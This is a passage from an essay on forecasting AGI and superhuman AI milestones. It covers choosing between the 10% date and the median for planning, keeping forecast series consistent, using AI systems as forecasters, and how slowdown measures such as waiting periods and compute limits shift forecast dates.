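A planner could prepare for the median date or for the date by which the milestone has a 10% chance of having happened. LEAP's published figures don't include a 10% date for AGI. If the probability before 2039 is spread evenly, the 10% date falls around 2033, about 24 years before the overall median.

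The case for the earlier date is that being late could be much worse than being early. 80,000 Hours compares this to a flight that 30% of experts expect to explode, which people would refuse to board even though most experts disagreed. Preparation also takes time, so a government that waits until the odds of disaster pass 50% may have nothing ready.

This argument works when the event is likely enough to justify the precaution. Suppose a precaution causes a loss of *C* but would prevent a loss of *B* if the event came before a given date. It is worth taking if the chance of the event by then is greater than *C*/*B*. The right date to use is therefore the 10% date if *C* is a tenth of *B*, and the median if *C* is half of *B*. A shutdown drill causes little disruption compared with losing control of AI, so it could be worthwhile at 1%. Stopping all AI development would cause a far greater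 loss, so it needs a higher probability or a larger prevented loss to justify it.

Using the 10% date can make people abandon work that would probably have finished in time. A ten-year project that ends on that date still has a 90% chance of being early enough. If it would do three times as much good as a two-year project that was certain to finish in time, it would be the better choice as long as its own chance of finishing in time was above a third. Someone choosing between them needs the whole range of dates, not just the 10% date or the median.

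Early dates can also damage trust. If campaigners talk as though 2027 is the deadline and nothing happens, the public may ignore them in 2030, even if the campaigners gave 2027 only a modest chance. The 10% date is also harder to estimate because it depends on the early tail, where a few confident people can shift a pooled forecast a lot.

Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events will happen after 2027, or if it assumes they will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. That is sensible for a movement or a government, which can divide its work between emergency measures and slower projects. An individual often can't do both, and may do better to choose whichever kind others are neglecting.

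### Keeping a series going

Organisers should retire a question when its answer would no longer change anyone's forecast for the milestone, or when nobody is willing to run its tests. Closing it immediately would break the record, so they can first open the replacement and ask the same people to forecast both questions for about six months.

Suppose the medians during this overlap are 2033 for the old question and 2036 for the new one. If the new median later falls to 2034, subtracting the three-year difference would continue the old line on a chart at 2031. This assumes the gap between the two events stays constant, but the gap could shrink if progress speeds up. It is safer to mark the break on the chart and also show the two series separately.

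The AI Futures Project's updates show why the break needs marking. In January, April and August its main milestone was the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In November it was the superhuman AI researcher. Joining the published dates into one line would mix revisions to the forecasts with a change in the milestone being forecast.

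Each update should also explain what moved the date. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. As the AI Futures Project explained, Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The reasons were a mixture:

- METR had revised its task time horizon measure.
- New models had continued the fast trend.
- Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of how long the horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5.
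- Kokotajlo now thought that an 80% horizon of one year would be enough to automate coding, where he had previously required three.

Only some of this was news about AI. The last change was a judgement about what the measure means, though an impressive new model prompted it. Going from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), which at four months each brings the date forward by about six months on a steady trend. Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half, so most of the shift probably came from the faster trend.

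By August the team had less confidence in the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, pointed out that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does. They added methods based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up engineers. Their dates became only slightly earlier, but they were somewhat more confident in them. A chart of medians would have shown almost no change, even though the evidence behind the forecast had improved.

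A median can also move because different people are forecasting. Suppose 60 people say 2035 and 40 say 2045, so the median is 2035. If 50 newcomers all say 2045, the median jumps by ten years without anyone changing their mind. Comparing the same people at both times avoids this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for its question about AI's importance by 2040, using the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered both surveys. Their averages rose, so newcomers can't have caused the rise. Most people moved very little. Among participants, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more and 11% fell by more.

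The people who keep answering may differ from those who leave. If sceptics drop out, a matched comparison accurately describes those who remain but can't show what the sceptics would now say. Metaculus could publish a similar figure for its AGI questions, alongside the overall median. Both figures should account for the passing of time, which moves the median later whenever an open question fails to resolve.

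### What AI forecasters can add

AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters on short-range questions. In Metaculus's contests between bots and professional forecasters, a negative score means the professionals won. Wilson reports that the best bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports similar results from the institute's own test in July.

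Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the second result. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The institute last collected superforecasts for the test in 2024, when the forecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts. An earlier model's answers also correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the prices they were given, and that none clearly did better.

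Copying a prediction market's price is a good way to forecast an election, but it is less useful for AI milestones because the available prices and median forecasts have the same wording problems and delays that make people want another opinion. If an AI system reads the Metaculus forecast and repeats it, averaging the two counts the same opinion twice. Organisers could ask the system to forecast once without seeing other people's numbers and again after seeing them.

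The main advantage of AI forecasters is that they do tedious research cheaply. Alexander asked one for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7% after five minutes, citing 212 sources, and cost him $8. A second system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement suggests that AI can do much of the routine work of a human panel, though it doesn't show that the forecasts for 2040 are right.

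For AI milestones, an organiser could ask the same system on the same day for forecasts under LEAP's definition, both Metaculus definitions and the AI Futures Project's. Because the forecaster would be the same, the differences between its answers would roughly show how much the definitions matter. The organiser could repeat this every week. Alexander adds that AI systems don't have to bet, so people can ask them directly what a policy would cause, even if nobody could ever score the answer.

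If an organiser replaces an AI model with a newer one and the forecast date moves earlier, they should run the old model on the same evidence to find out whether the news or the new model caused the change. Good scores on elections and interest rates may also be weak evidence that a model can forecast unprecedented events. Alexander asked two systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres, and got answers of 1% and 2.2%. He hopes for such a treaty and was not persuaded, because he thought the question was too different from those the systems had forecast well. He admitted that it looked bad to reject the first forecast that challenged his views.

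### Forecasts that prompt prevention

Any AI forecast has to include the chance of a slowdown, and forecasts can change that chance. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave the speed of AI progress since the summer as one reason to slow down. In November, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed training a model. If enough companies and governments respond to early forecast dates by slowing AI development, the milestones will arrive later than forecast. Talk of imminent AGI can also speed up development by attracting investors and making rivals hurry.

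The measures so far would change the dates very little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimated the effects of Anthropic's six-week delay and of waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model for AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) studied the waiting periods using the model from Lifland's group. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimated the effect of limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

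| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks for SAR, 4 weeks for TED-AI | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | 37 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day waiting period | 2 months for SAR, 3.5–5 months for TED-AI | Lifland |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
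| 15% limit on computing power from January 2027 | 1 year for the "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

The waiting periods have a limited effect because researchers can keep using the best model already deployed, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks the figure of 2–3 days is a slight underestimate. All these figures come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

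A forecast that assumes no slowdown can't be compared directly with one that allows for it. Suppose someone thinks a superhuman AI researcher has a 55% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and that a slowdown is 25% likely. Their overall forecast is 0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 10%, or about 44%. If they later raise the chance of a slowdown to 60%, their overall forecast falls to 28%, even though their view of the technology hasn't changed. Publishing both conditional forecasts and the chance of a slowdown would let readers see which of them changed.

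The assumption also gives forecasters a possible excuse if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, because they could blame any of the measures in the table. To prevent this, they should decide in advance how large a slowdown has to be to void the forecast, such as a delay of at least six months as estimated with their own model. By that standard, the 15% limit would count but Anthropic's six-week delay would not, so a forecaster who had given 2027 a high chance could not use that delay to excuse a wrong forecast.
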